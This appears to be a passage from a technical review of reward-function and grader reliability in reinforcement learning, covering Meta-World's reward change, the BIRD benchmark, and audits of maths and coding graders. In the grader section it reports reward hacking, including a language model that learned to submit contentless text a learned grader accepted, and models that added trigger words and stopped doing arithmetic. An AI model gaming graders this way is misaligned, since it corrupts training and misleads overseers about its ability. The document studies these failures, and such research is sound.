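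The documentation also had errors. An earlier Farama Foundation description of Ant gives the forward reward as the position before the action minus the position after it, which would reward the ant for walking backwards. The next sentence correctly describes the reward as positive for forward movement. The formula for Pusher's fingertip term uses the distance to the target, but the text next to it describes the distance to the object. An arm trained on the printed formula would have an incentive to move its fingertip to the target and leave the object behind.

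The Farama Foundation's *mo ant* page describes a version of Ant with several separate rewards and explains how to combine them to recover the reward of Ant-v5, but its example code mistakenly creates the v4 version of the task. The two versions of Ant treat the contact cost differently by default, so a researcher who copies the example may not get the Ant-v5 reward.

### Two reward functions for every Meta-World task

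The changes to Ant were mostly small, but Meta-World, a benchmark with 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, replaced all its reward functions at once. Many of its users did not realise this for years. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what had happened in *Meta-World+*.

The benchmark's creators based the original rewards, now known as V1, on a single task in which the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere else. The arm earned reward for following a fixed sequence of steps: move above the object, lower the gripper, close it, lift the object clear of any walls, carry it over the goal and put it down. For other tasks, the creators removed the steps that did not apply. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but in others an agent could maximise the reward without ever achieving a high success rate.

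The V2 rewards use a different method. Each reward function consists of conditions, such as the gripper being close to the object, and each condition gets a score between 0 and 1 according to how nearly it holds. To combine two scores a and b, the code uses a formula called the Hamacher product:

ab / (a + b − ab)

If both scores are 0.5, the result is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. If a is 1, the formula reduces to b, so a condition that already holds no longer affects the reward. The code multiplies the final score by 10.

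| | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, pick-and-place task | Slightly below 0 to about 1,200 | 0 to 10 |
| Scale across tasks | Varies widely | Similar |
| Dependence on earlier steps | Yes, it remembers whether the gripper has closed | No |
| Prescribed movements | Many, such as lifting the object over walls | Few |

V2 removed much of the shaping that Knox and colleagues object to in driving rewards, but its designers tuned the rewards by trial and error with a single algorithm, PPO. They added conditions to a task's reward until PPO learned the task well enough, and they chose the factor of 10 because PPO seemed to do better with it. PPO eventually reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Tuning rewards with one algorithm risks the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues studied, although the re-runs described below suggest that V2 also suits other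 algorithms.

At some point, the V2 reward overwrote V1 in Meta-World's code. Results could look comparable even if papers didn't mention the change, because Meta-World measures success separately from reward. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) describes the success measure as 1 if the relevant object ends up close enough to its goal and 0 otherwise. A 70% success rate therefore means the same thing under both rewards, but it may be much harder to reach with one of them. If the papers had reported returns, the difference between 1,200 and 10 would have been obvious.

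### Running three algorithms on both versions

McLean and colleagues re-ran several algorithms that train one agent on many tasks at once, including MOORE, PaCo and Soft-Modularization. The 2024 paper that introduced MOORE had compared it with the two older algorithms, but the Soft-Modularization score came from training on V1, while the MOORE and PaCo scores came from V2. All figures below are percentages of successful runs.

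| Algorithm | Tasks | Published | V1 re-run | V2 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Modularization | 10 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 10 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 10 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| Soft-Modularization | 50 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 50 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 50 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

On the set of 10 tasks, Soft-Modularization ranks last of the three algorithms in the published figures, 17 points behind MOORE. In the re-runs, it ranks first with either reward, 10 points ahead of MOORE on V1 and about 2 points ahead on V2. The order of all three algorithms is the same on both versions. Soft-Modularization, the oldest of the three, ranked last in the published figures because they mixed the two versions.

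The newer reward raises Soft-Modularization's score by 13.5 points, which closes most of the published gap with MOORE. The rest of the change comes from MOORE, which scored 5.5 points lower in the re-run than in its own paper. Soft-Modularization's 2-point lead on V2 is too small to prove that it is better, but the results don't support the claim that MOORE was a large improvement over Soft-Modularization.

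The results for 50 tasks are less clear. The main comparison gives MOORE 65.3 on V2, level with Soft-Modularization, but an appendix gives 72.0 for what appears to be the same experiment. If the appendix is right, MOORE leads by about 6 points.

PaCo's published score has a similar problem. The 2024 paper lists it as 85.4 on 10 tasks, but PaCo's own paper reported 71.6, according to the same appendix. The re-run score of 73.6 is close to 71.6, so the 85.4 seems to come from something other than the reward change.

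PaCo's drop to 26.2 on V1 may also exaggerate the effect of the reward. McLean and colleagues took each algorithm's settings from its original paper, so PaCo and MOORE ran on V1 with settings chosen for V2. Tuning them for V1 might have recovered some of the loss. Soft-Modularization ran on V2 with settings chosen for V1, yet it still improved.

The published results for PCGrad, a 2020 algorithm that reduces conflicts between tasks during training, may be impossible to check. The reported success rates were 90% on 10 tasks and 70% on 50, but McLean and colleagues got 70.5% and 45.8% with V1. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists. If so, the recovered V1 rewards may not be the ones used in every early paper.

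### Why the scale of a reward matters

All the algorithms in the table build on SAC, which trains a neural network to estimate the future return of each action. Such *value-based* methods are sensitive to the size of rewards because the network has to predict their sum. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a reward of 1,200 at every step has a return approaching 1,200 / (1 − 0.99) = 120,000, compared with 1,000 for an agent that receives 10 per step.

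Training usually minimises the square of the prediction error. If the network's estimate is 10% too low, the squared error is 12,000² = 144 million when the correct value is 120,000, and 100² = 10,000 when it is 1,000. For a single task, a researcher could largely correct for this by dividing all rewards by a constant. When one network learns many tasks, dividing by a shared constant leaves the differences in scale between them. A task whose rewards are ten times as large contributes a hundred times as much squared error for the same relative mistake, so training mostly reduces the error on that task and does little for the others.

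Reward scale also changes the agent's objective. An agent trained on several tasks maximises its average return across them, so when it can't do every task well, it does best to favour the tasks with the largest rewards. The success rate counts every task equally. V2 gives all the tasks a similar maximum reward, which brings the training objective closer to the success rate.

McLean and colleagues cite the network's prediction error, which was far lower with V2 than with V1, as evidence for this explanation. The difference in reward scale weakens this evidence, because rewards 120 times smaller would reduce the squared error by a factor of 14,400 even if the network's relative accuracy stayed the same. V2 also differs from V1 in content and, unlike V1, doesn't depend on earlier steps that the agent may not remember. Dividing each V1 reward by the maximum for its task, and changing nothing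 else, would show how much of the improvement comes from scale.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested two meta-learning algorithms, MAML and RL². The agent trained on some tasks and then had to adapt quickly to five new ones. MAML performed about equally well with V1 and V2. RL² matched it with V2 but did much worse with V1.

McLean and colleagues attribute MAML's stability to its baseline, a predicted return which it compares with the actual return that followed an action. In these experiments, the baseline was a linear function fitted afresh to each batch of runs. It could therefore adjust immediately to rewards of any size, whereas a neural network has to learn large values gradually.

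RL² used the same kind of baseline, but its policy also takes past rewards as input to infer which task it is in. The raw V1 rewards could exceed 1,000, and neural networks learn poorly from inputs that large. RL²'s low score on V1 matched the one in the original Meta-World paper. The weakness early readers saw in RL² may therefore have been due largely to the size of the rewards, and rescaling that input might have removed it.

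### What version numbers solve

A version number lets researchers state which reward they used and lets others run it again. The new release of Meta-World keeps both the V1 and V2 rewards, and users must choose between them. McLean and colleagues decided against writing a third set, which would have made another group of results incomparable. Task names now end in "v3" even though no V3 reward exists, so a paper that gives only the task name still leaves out the reward version.

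Version numbers are reliable only if maintainers change them whenever behaviour changes, which they have not always done. The Farama Foundation warns that Humanoid's body changed slightly with Gym release 0.21 while the task kept the names v2 and v3, and that results from before and after that release are not comparable.

A task's version number also doesn't identify the software underneath, and Ant-v3 behaves in two different ways depending on that software. The maintainers handled a later problem with Pusher better. The object in Pusher was lighter than air, which older versions of MuJoCo hid and MuJoCo 3 revealed. Gymnasium now raises an error if Pusher-v4 is run with MuJoCo 3 or later, which is inconvenient but prevents a silent change like the one that affected Ant. Pusher-v5 has a heavier object.

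Copies of a benchmark add further variation. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* describes its Ant as the one implemented in Gymnasium, but turns contact forces off by default, as v4 did. EnvPool lists 27 observed values for Ant-v5, compared with 105 in Gymnasium, and has a setting that imitates versions before v5. Two papers could both name Ant and report the same reward weights even though their agents received different observations.

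Rewards can also change outside the task. Researchers often use a *wrapper*, a piece of code that modifies what passes between the environment and the algorithm. Gymnasium has one that rescales rewards during training. Until April 2026, the variant for running several environments at once behaved differently from the ordinary one. The correction changed the rewards some agents receive, but no task got a new version number because the wrapper isn't part of any task.

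Other benchmark changes leave the reward formula alone but alter another part of the problem specification. In CarRacing, completing the track used to truncate the run, as if time had run out. Since v3, released in 2024, it terminates the run. An algorithm that treats truncation and termination differently would previously have expected more reward beyond the finish line. The Fetch robot-arm tasks needed a new version because, according to the Farama Foundation, their starting states did not match the documentation. Taxi, a grid task in which the agent drives passengers around, reached v4 in April 2026 because its rainy-weather option, added less than a year earlier, had never worked as described.

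Copying a score from another paper is risky even with complete version information, because the settings and the amount of training may also differ. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run the competing algorithms themselves, but this takes a lot of computing time. An experiment on all 50 Meta-World tasks took them about 25 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for 10 tasks. They added an intermediate set of 25 tasks that takes about 12 hours, partly so that more researchers have enough compute to repeat a result before they cite it.

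## Testing benchmark rewards with trained and scripted policies

A benchmark's reward function can reward the wrong behaviour even after its maintainers have fixed every bug in the change log. To test for this, researchers take a policy that earns a high return and ask people whether it does what the benchmark's designers wanted. They can train the policy or write a *scripted policy* by hand, such as a short program that makes a robot hop.

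In the best-known early case, from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many by exploiting loopholes. Such accounts show that loopholes exist but not how common they are, because researchers tend to write up only the striking cases.

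### How BIRD produces policies to judge

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code. A typical search has five steps:

1. The language model, Claude Opus 5, writes eight reward functions from a description of the task and the environment. It does not see the reference reward.
2. A program checks that each function runs and returns finite numbers.
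3. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each function.
4. The system ranks the policies. Most systems use the reference reward or the benchmark's success measure. Others, such as *RDA* (2026), have a model judge frames from a video of the policy.
5. The language model revises the winning function, and the cycle repeats until the search has trained 40 policies over five rounds.

No policy trains directly on the reference reward, but BIRD uses it to judge the finished policies. If a robot scores well on the reference reward but people say it isn't walking, the problem lies at least partly in the reference reward, not only in the machine-written one.

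### High scores on walking and crawling

HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated two-legged robot. BIRD summarises the walking reward as the product of scores for upright posture, forward speed up to 1 metre per second, and gentle use of the motors. The crawling reward requires a low body and a position inside a tunnel.

Two raters watched clips of 67 learned policies on these two tasks. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the paper describes the robots as flailing.

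The 75% threshold was probably lower than it sounds. For its human ratings, BIRD counts a return of 700 over 1,000 steps as a full score, so 75% would be a return of 525, about half of the possible maximum. The paper concludes that robots can maximise these rewards without walking or crawling as a human would, but such scores can't show that. The nine policies also don't show that high scores go with odd gaits, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible and policies with low scores looked just as strange.

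### What the scripted policies add

A strange gait may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward function. *HumanoidBench* (2024) describes another task, in which a robot has to jump over hurdles. Trained robots ran at the right speed but then braced themselves against the hurdle to avoid falling. Jumping would have earned more reward, but the robots never learned to do it.

The BIRD team ruled out this explanation for walking and crawling by writing two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earn reference rewards comparable to those of the nine learned policies. Neither policy was trained, so the scores can only come from the reward function and the simulator. Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing with staying parked is a similar test, but these movements are too complicated to work out on paper, so the simulator calculates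 their returns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a similar check when a trained policy does something that looks physically impossible. If a scripted policy can reproduce it, the simulator probably has a bug.

The backward hop scores well because *HumanoidBench* defines forward as a fixed direction in the simulated world, whichever way the robot faces. BIRD doesn't explain why rocking in place also scores so well. The reward may depend on speed at each moment and not penalise moving back. In that case, a robot that moves forward at 1 metre per second for 0.6 seconds and jerks back at 1.5 metres per second for 0.4 seconds would get nowhere but earn the full speed reward 60% of the time. BIRD's own success measure for walking, the average forward speed over the whole run, should be close to zero for this robot, but the backward hop would still pass.

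A robot that walks normally at 1 metre per second should earn close to the maximum return, and BIRD doesn't report a natural walk's return for comparison. The scripts therefore don't show that the reward function scores hopping above walking, and the flaw looks more like a missing attribute, such as the direction the robot faces, than a wrong ranking of behaviours.

Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, had already found undesirable behaviour under HumanoidBench rewards without training a policy. At each step, their planner searched up to a second ahead for the actions with the best outcome. When the task was to push a box to a target, the robot threw itself into postures from which it could not recover. The fault lies in the termination condition, because the run ends when the box arrives and the robot loses no reward by falling over afterwards.

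Meser and colleagues' walking result is harder to interpret. The robot earned a high reward for two seconds, the normal length of a run, but almost none when the researchers let it continue. So the reward does penalise losing balance, but the planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead and may not have anticipated the loss of balance. The researchers added seven terms for posture, balance and smooth movement. One concerns the direction the robot faces, which would discourage the backward hop.

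### Human ratings on four benchmarks

The BIRD raters scored 257 clips without knowing which system had produced them. They rated *completion* (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both rescaled to a 0–1 scale.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average score | Average human rating |
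|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo tasks from Gymnasium | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax, care tasks for a robot arm | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

These correlations provide less evidence about reference rewards than they seem to. On Meta-World, for example, the score comes from a success flag, not the reward. HumanoidBench is the only benchmark where BIRD clearly compares the ratings with the reference reward itself.

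The two lowest correlations also have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, they gave lower scores because they did not regard the rewarded movement as walking or crawling. Most of their HumanoidBench ratings were also close to zero, which left little variation to correlate with the benchmark's scores.

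One Assistax policy shows why watching videos is not enough. The robot arm's task was to scratch a patient's itch, and the policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences.

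Both raters were among the paper's authors and knew the study's purpose. On clips that both had seen, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Naturalness isn't always part of the task, since a robot arm that opens a drawer with an odd movement has still opened the drawer. That objection is weaker for HumanoidBench, where the raters also gave low marks for completion. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings across the benchmarks, only 11 looked clearly unnatural.

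Replacing the human raters with a model would weaken the test. Claude Opus 5's ratings of high-scoring policies, which an auditor most needs to judge correctly, differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

### Reward code written by language models

The reward functions that language models write look much like human ones. According to BIRD, most are weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjust the weights, as many human designers do by trial and error. Writing several candidates at once doesn't guarantee variety. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows two functions that Eureka produced in the same round for the Ant robot. One calls its main term "forward_velocity_reward" and the other "velocity_reward", but the logic is the same.

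*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) follows one reward function through four revisions. The task was to get trucks to drive in convoys, which saves fuel. The first revision replaced the original function with one based on a new idea. The second and third changed only the weights, and both did slightly worse than the first. The fourth added a reward for staying in a convoy to the first revision, and this improved performance.

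The BIRD team also measured the distance between the machine-written rewards and the reference rewards. On their scale, 0 means two reward functions have the same best policies, and unrelated functions score about 0.7. On Meta-World, three of the four systems measured produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference, and the fourth about 0.3. Five rounds of revision brought the rewards significantly closer in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and moved them further away in 10. Closer rewards didn't lead to better policies. The comparison used steps from competent policies, so it would miss a loophole in situations that only a bad policy reaches.

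Some errors in machine-written code are easy to catch because the program fails. In the convoy study, GPT-4o wrote 600 reward functions, of which 545 ran. Thirty-four of the failures involved undefined variables, 15 were syntax errors and 6 were errors such as division by zero. When the model first had to answer questions about the environment's code, 596 of 600 ran. *Text2Touch* (2025) reports frequent syntax and type errors in a robot-hand task with more than 70 variables. Listing every variable and its type in the prompt reduced these errors.

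A reward function can run without errors and still specify the wrong task. GPT-4o's first convoy reward included a term for time, although the instructions were to ignore time. The automatic checks in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) would not catch this mistake, because they test only whether the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type.

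The BIRD team tried a stricter check that required each reward function to give an expert's run a higher return than a random policy's. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the team dropped it. By contrast, most of the driving rewards failed Knox and colleagues' crash comparison. Almost any plausible reward ranks an expert above random movement, so a useful test needs a bad run that resembles a likely mistake, such as the backward hop. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends a related safeguard for tasks that models generate, in which people write checks that are hidden from the system and use them to estimate how many faulty tasks it accepts.

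Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, inspected reward code for small grid worlds. In one, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One machine-written function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moves forward on two steps out of three has a return approaching 0.02 × ⅔ / 0.01 = 1.3, while the environment gives a reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal. The function therefore makes circling more valuable than finishing. This calculation would have exposed the flaw before training.

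The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment's interface, such as treating the action numbers as compass directions. When the prompt described the interface in full, every function used in training passed a check for invalid actions and undocumented data.

On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2% of the time with no shaping, 58% with rewards the model wrote in one attempt, and 100% with hand-written shaping. In another grid world, where the agent must avoid lava, the model's rewards lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%.

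Wang and colleagues also automated part of the audit. Their program warned the language model about possible loopholes whenever the average return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This rule worked badly for simulated running robots, which have no success flag. The program recorded their success rate as zero and their return as about 2,000, so it issued a warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

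Machine-written rewards can also favour one outcome at the expense of others. *medR* (2026) tested reward code for treatment decisions in intensive care. A policy trained with GPT-5's reward code for sepsis scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence, which *medR* attributes to inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and the scores are estimates from existing patient records rather than results from treating patients with these policies.

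## Audits of the coded graders used to train language models

Many of the reward functions researchers have written since 2025 are *graders*. A grader compares a language model's finished answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It scores the language model itself, unlike the reward code that language models write for robots, which scores a robot's movements.

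A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing answer scores −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write answers like those with positive scores. If all eight answers get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

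### A short answer check

A very simple grader for mathematics might look like this:

```
def grade(answer, reference):
    answer = answer.replace(" ", "")
    reference = reference.replace(" ", "")
    return 1 if answer == reference else 0
```

Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{4}`, a quarter in the typesetting language LaTeX. The function gives 0 to `0.25` and to `\dfrac{1}{4}`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. Real graders have many more rules, but their programmers can't foresee every case. According to *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the widely used grader Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`. Another grader accepted it, but both rejected "C" when the reference was "(C)".

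### Error rates of mathematics graders

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based graders. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels closely matched human labels in a check of 1,000 answers. On the strongest model's answers, the graders were correct over 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on a set of harder problems. The graders also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

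In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used two language models to recheck 226,000 answers that one rule-based grader had rejected. The models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, so it isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14%, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The first measure rises as the model improves, even if the grader stays the same. For example, if a grader rejects 14% of correct answers and every wrong one, 12% of its rejections are mistakes when the model is right half the time, and 36% are mistakes when the model is right 80% of the time.

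*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested graders without labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop. Four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages don't predict how many answers a grader would misjudge in training.

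One of the four configurations also accepted wrong answers, because it allowed a relative error of 0.0001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer it could parse when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The tolerance might suit a measured length, but it is wrong for a counting problem. CARLA's collision weight had a similar problem of scale.

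A language model used as the grader can make more errors than a rule-based grader, especially by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based grader had 10.4% wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances, while the language model had 16.2% wrong rejections and 33.6% wrong acceptances.

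Error rates can be much lower when designers calibrate a grader for its domain. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 1,200 cases in which a grader for scientific computing tasks wrongly accepted three outputs and wrongly rejected six. The six wrongly rejected outputs described equivalent surfaces with different meshes.

### Audits of evaluation benchmarks

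Evaluation benchmarks use similar graders to measure finished models. A grading error in a benchmark makes the score wrong, but the same error in training can change what the model learns.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known guide to these errors, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on a study of 17 benchmarks for AI agents. The checklist has separate parts for task validity (an agent can solve the task only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (the grader passes an outcome only if the agent succeeded), and how benchmarks report their results.

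| Grading method | Examples of what the checklist asks |
|---|---|
| Matching text | Does the grader accept equivalent wording? Can an agent pass by guessing? |
| Running tests | Has someone verified the tests and measured how much of the code they exercise? |
| Comparing final states | Does the reference include every state that success could produce? |
| Asking a language model | Is there evidence that its judgements are accurate and consistent? |

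Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. An agent that does nothing is a useful test case for these graders, as a parked car is for driving rewards. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the time, because some requests are deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

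Audits of software benchmarks have found many faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). The tests for at least 59.4% of these 138 tasks rejected correct solutions (Rajan, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 2026). OpenAI had picked tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so this rate doesn't apply to all 500. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a round of repairs to another benchmark, in which automated and human auditors flagged 200 of 731 tasks. Engineers then repaired 68 of the flagged tasks, discarded 89 and kept 43 unchanged.

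### Hidden tests in training sets

Training sets for coding agents have much the same structure as these benchmarks. Each task contains a software project, a description of a problem (the *issue*) and hidden tests from the project's later fix. Curators usually check only that the tests fail on the old code and pass on that fix, not whether they accept other correct fixes or reject wrong ones.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public training set of this kind. Language models from two families checked every condition that the tests imposed on a fix. If either family flagged a condition as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue, and the task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected one of them. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About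 half of these flaws involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Others involved exact wording or the names of internal functions.

The audit still relied on language models to judge whether an alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed that 33 demanded something an agent could not have worked out. Adding the missing requirements to the issues provided stronger confirmation. An untrained model then succeeded on an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight on the repaired tasks, while its results on unrepaired tasks did not change.

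Tests can also be too loose. On the tasks that Zhang and colleagues selected for training from the audited set, 26% of the distinct patches that passed broke something that had worked before. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined three other collections, with 17,861 tasks that ran properly. A language model wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the training grader, and at least one wrong patch passed on 5,351 tasks (30%).

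These counts show that tests can accept wrong code, but they don't measure how much wrong code has entered training. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and that developers had then used as training examples for a coding agent. None was identical to its reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model judged most of these differences harmless, such as a change of order, but classed 60 patches (6.9%) as wrong. A second model's review would raise the figure to 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the cases. In another training set, 5.4% of the patches checked were wrong.

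Other defects are unrelated to how strict the tests are. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments and merged 305 fixes into 114 of the environments' code repositories during the run. Some public collections had let the agent see reference solutions, one included empty task descriptions, and another lacked reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. Such repairs are sensible, but they mean the average reward may not measure the same thing at the start and end of training.

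*ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a smaller check, in which auditors read 20 randomly chosen agent environments. One had a wrong expected value, and five others had an unclear output format. Because the sample is so small, the true share with either fault could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%.

### How each kind of error affects training

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. If a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, a wrong answer earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. The difference between them is

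J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the model learns which answers are better only from J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A grader that rejects 14% of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.86, which should slow learning only slightly. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to prefer wrong answers.

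In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so J was 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of questions were reversed, so the formula does not fully predict the outcome of training.

Real graders repeat the same error on every answer of the same kind. One SWE-Gym issue requires a warning about an outdated feature but doesn't specify the wording, yet the hidden test accepts only the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two used the project's sentence and passed, while four others failed only this test. The passing attempts scored +1.73 and these four scored −0.58, so training pushed the model toward one wording over others that met the request equally well.

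In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a grader for sums of decimal numbers. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common piece of formatting, the model dropped the formatting and eventually did about as well as with a correct grader. Gupta and Joshi note that when the grader rejected correct answers in English, a model switched to Chinese.

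Wrong acceptances did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. The answers in a group then received nearly identical rewards, and accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The model added one such word to otherwise normal working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When a different word was chosen, the model adopted a style of answer that went with the word and stopped doing the arithmetic. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The grader made few wrong acceptances at the start of training, so an audit of error rates beforehand would not have predicted this collapse.

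This can also happen without planted errors. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers that the rules had rejected, and it became more accurate on their labelled set. When they used it as part of the reward, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to submit text that had no mathematical content but that the grader accepted. With a different kind of grader, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the reward and GPT-4o's assessment did not diverge in this way.

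### Retraining with corrected graders

A few studies corrected a grader or its tasks and then trained again. The table shows the change in scores on test problems that the models had not trained on.

| Study | Correction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A language model rechecks answers that the rules rejected | +2.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues | A small trained model does the same | +2.6 points |
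| Zhang and colleagues | Replace or repair tasks whose tests reject correct fixes | +2.4 and +2.7 points on two benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Also add tests that catch some wrong fixes | −0.1 and +1.1 points |

Reducing wrong rejections brought gains of two to three points each time. Zhang and colleagues did three training runs on the original set and three on the audited set, each with 512 tasks of similar difficulty. Every run on the audited set had a larger average gain across both benchmarks than any run on the original set. Chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty. Only 42 of the audited tasks had been repaired, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of replacing flawed tasks.

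Many developers instead drop every task that the model never solves, but doing so brought no overall gain over the original set. In that set, 74% of the never-solved tasks were flawed, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. A task on which every attempt fails provides no training signal under GRPO, so it mostly wastes computing time. The filter keeps flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, which do affect training.

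Tightening loose tests has had less consistent results. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks, using either about three original tests per task or about 105 generated ones. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but performance on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points. The wrong programs that passed were of the same kinds the models had written before training, and their share didn't grow over 400 steps. Liu and colleagues found better scores after strengthening tests for larger software tasks, though from single training runs.

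Benchmark scores may also understate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tests in their benchmarks accept wrong fixes too, so a model that learned to write fewer of them might not score higher.

Stricter tests can reject correct solutions. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the reference fix. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught wrong programs but made most correct ones run out of time. Anyone who tightens a grader therefore needs to test it on correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

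### Differences from rewards for control tasks

Most of the driving rewards failed because their designers weighted progress against collisions wrongly. A grader that returns only 0 or 1 has no such weights, and usually no reward shaping either. It typically fails in parsing, when it doesn't recognise a correct answer, or in coverage, when its tests omit something that matters. Of the flaws Knox and colleagues list, the missing attribute is the closest to these.

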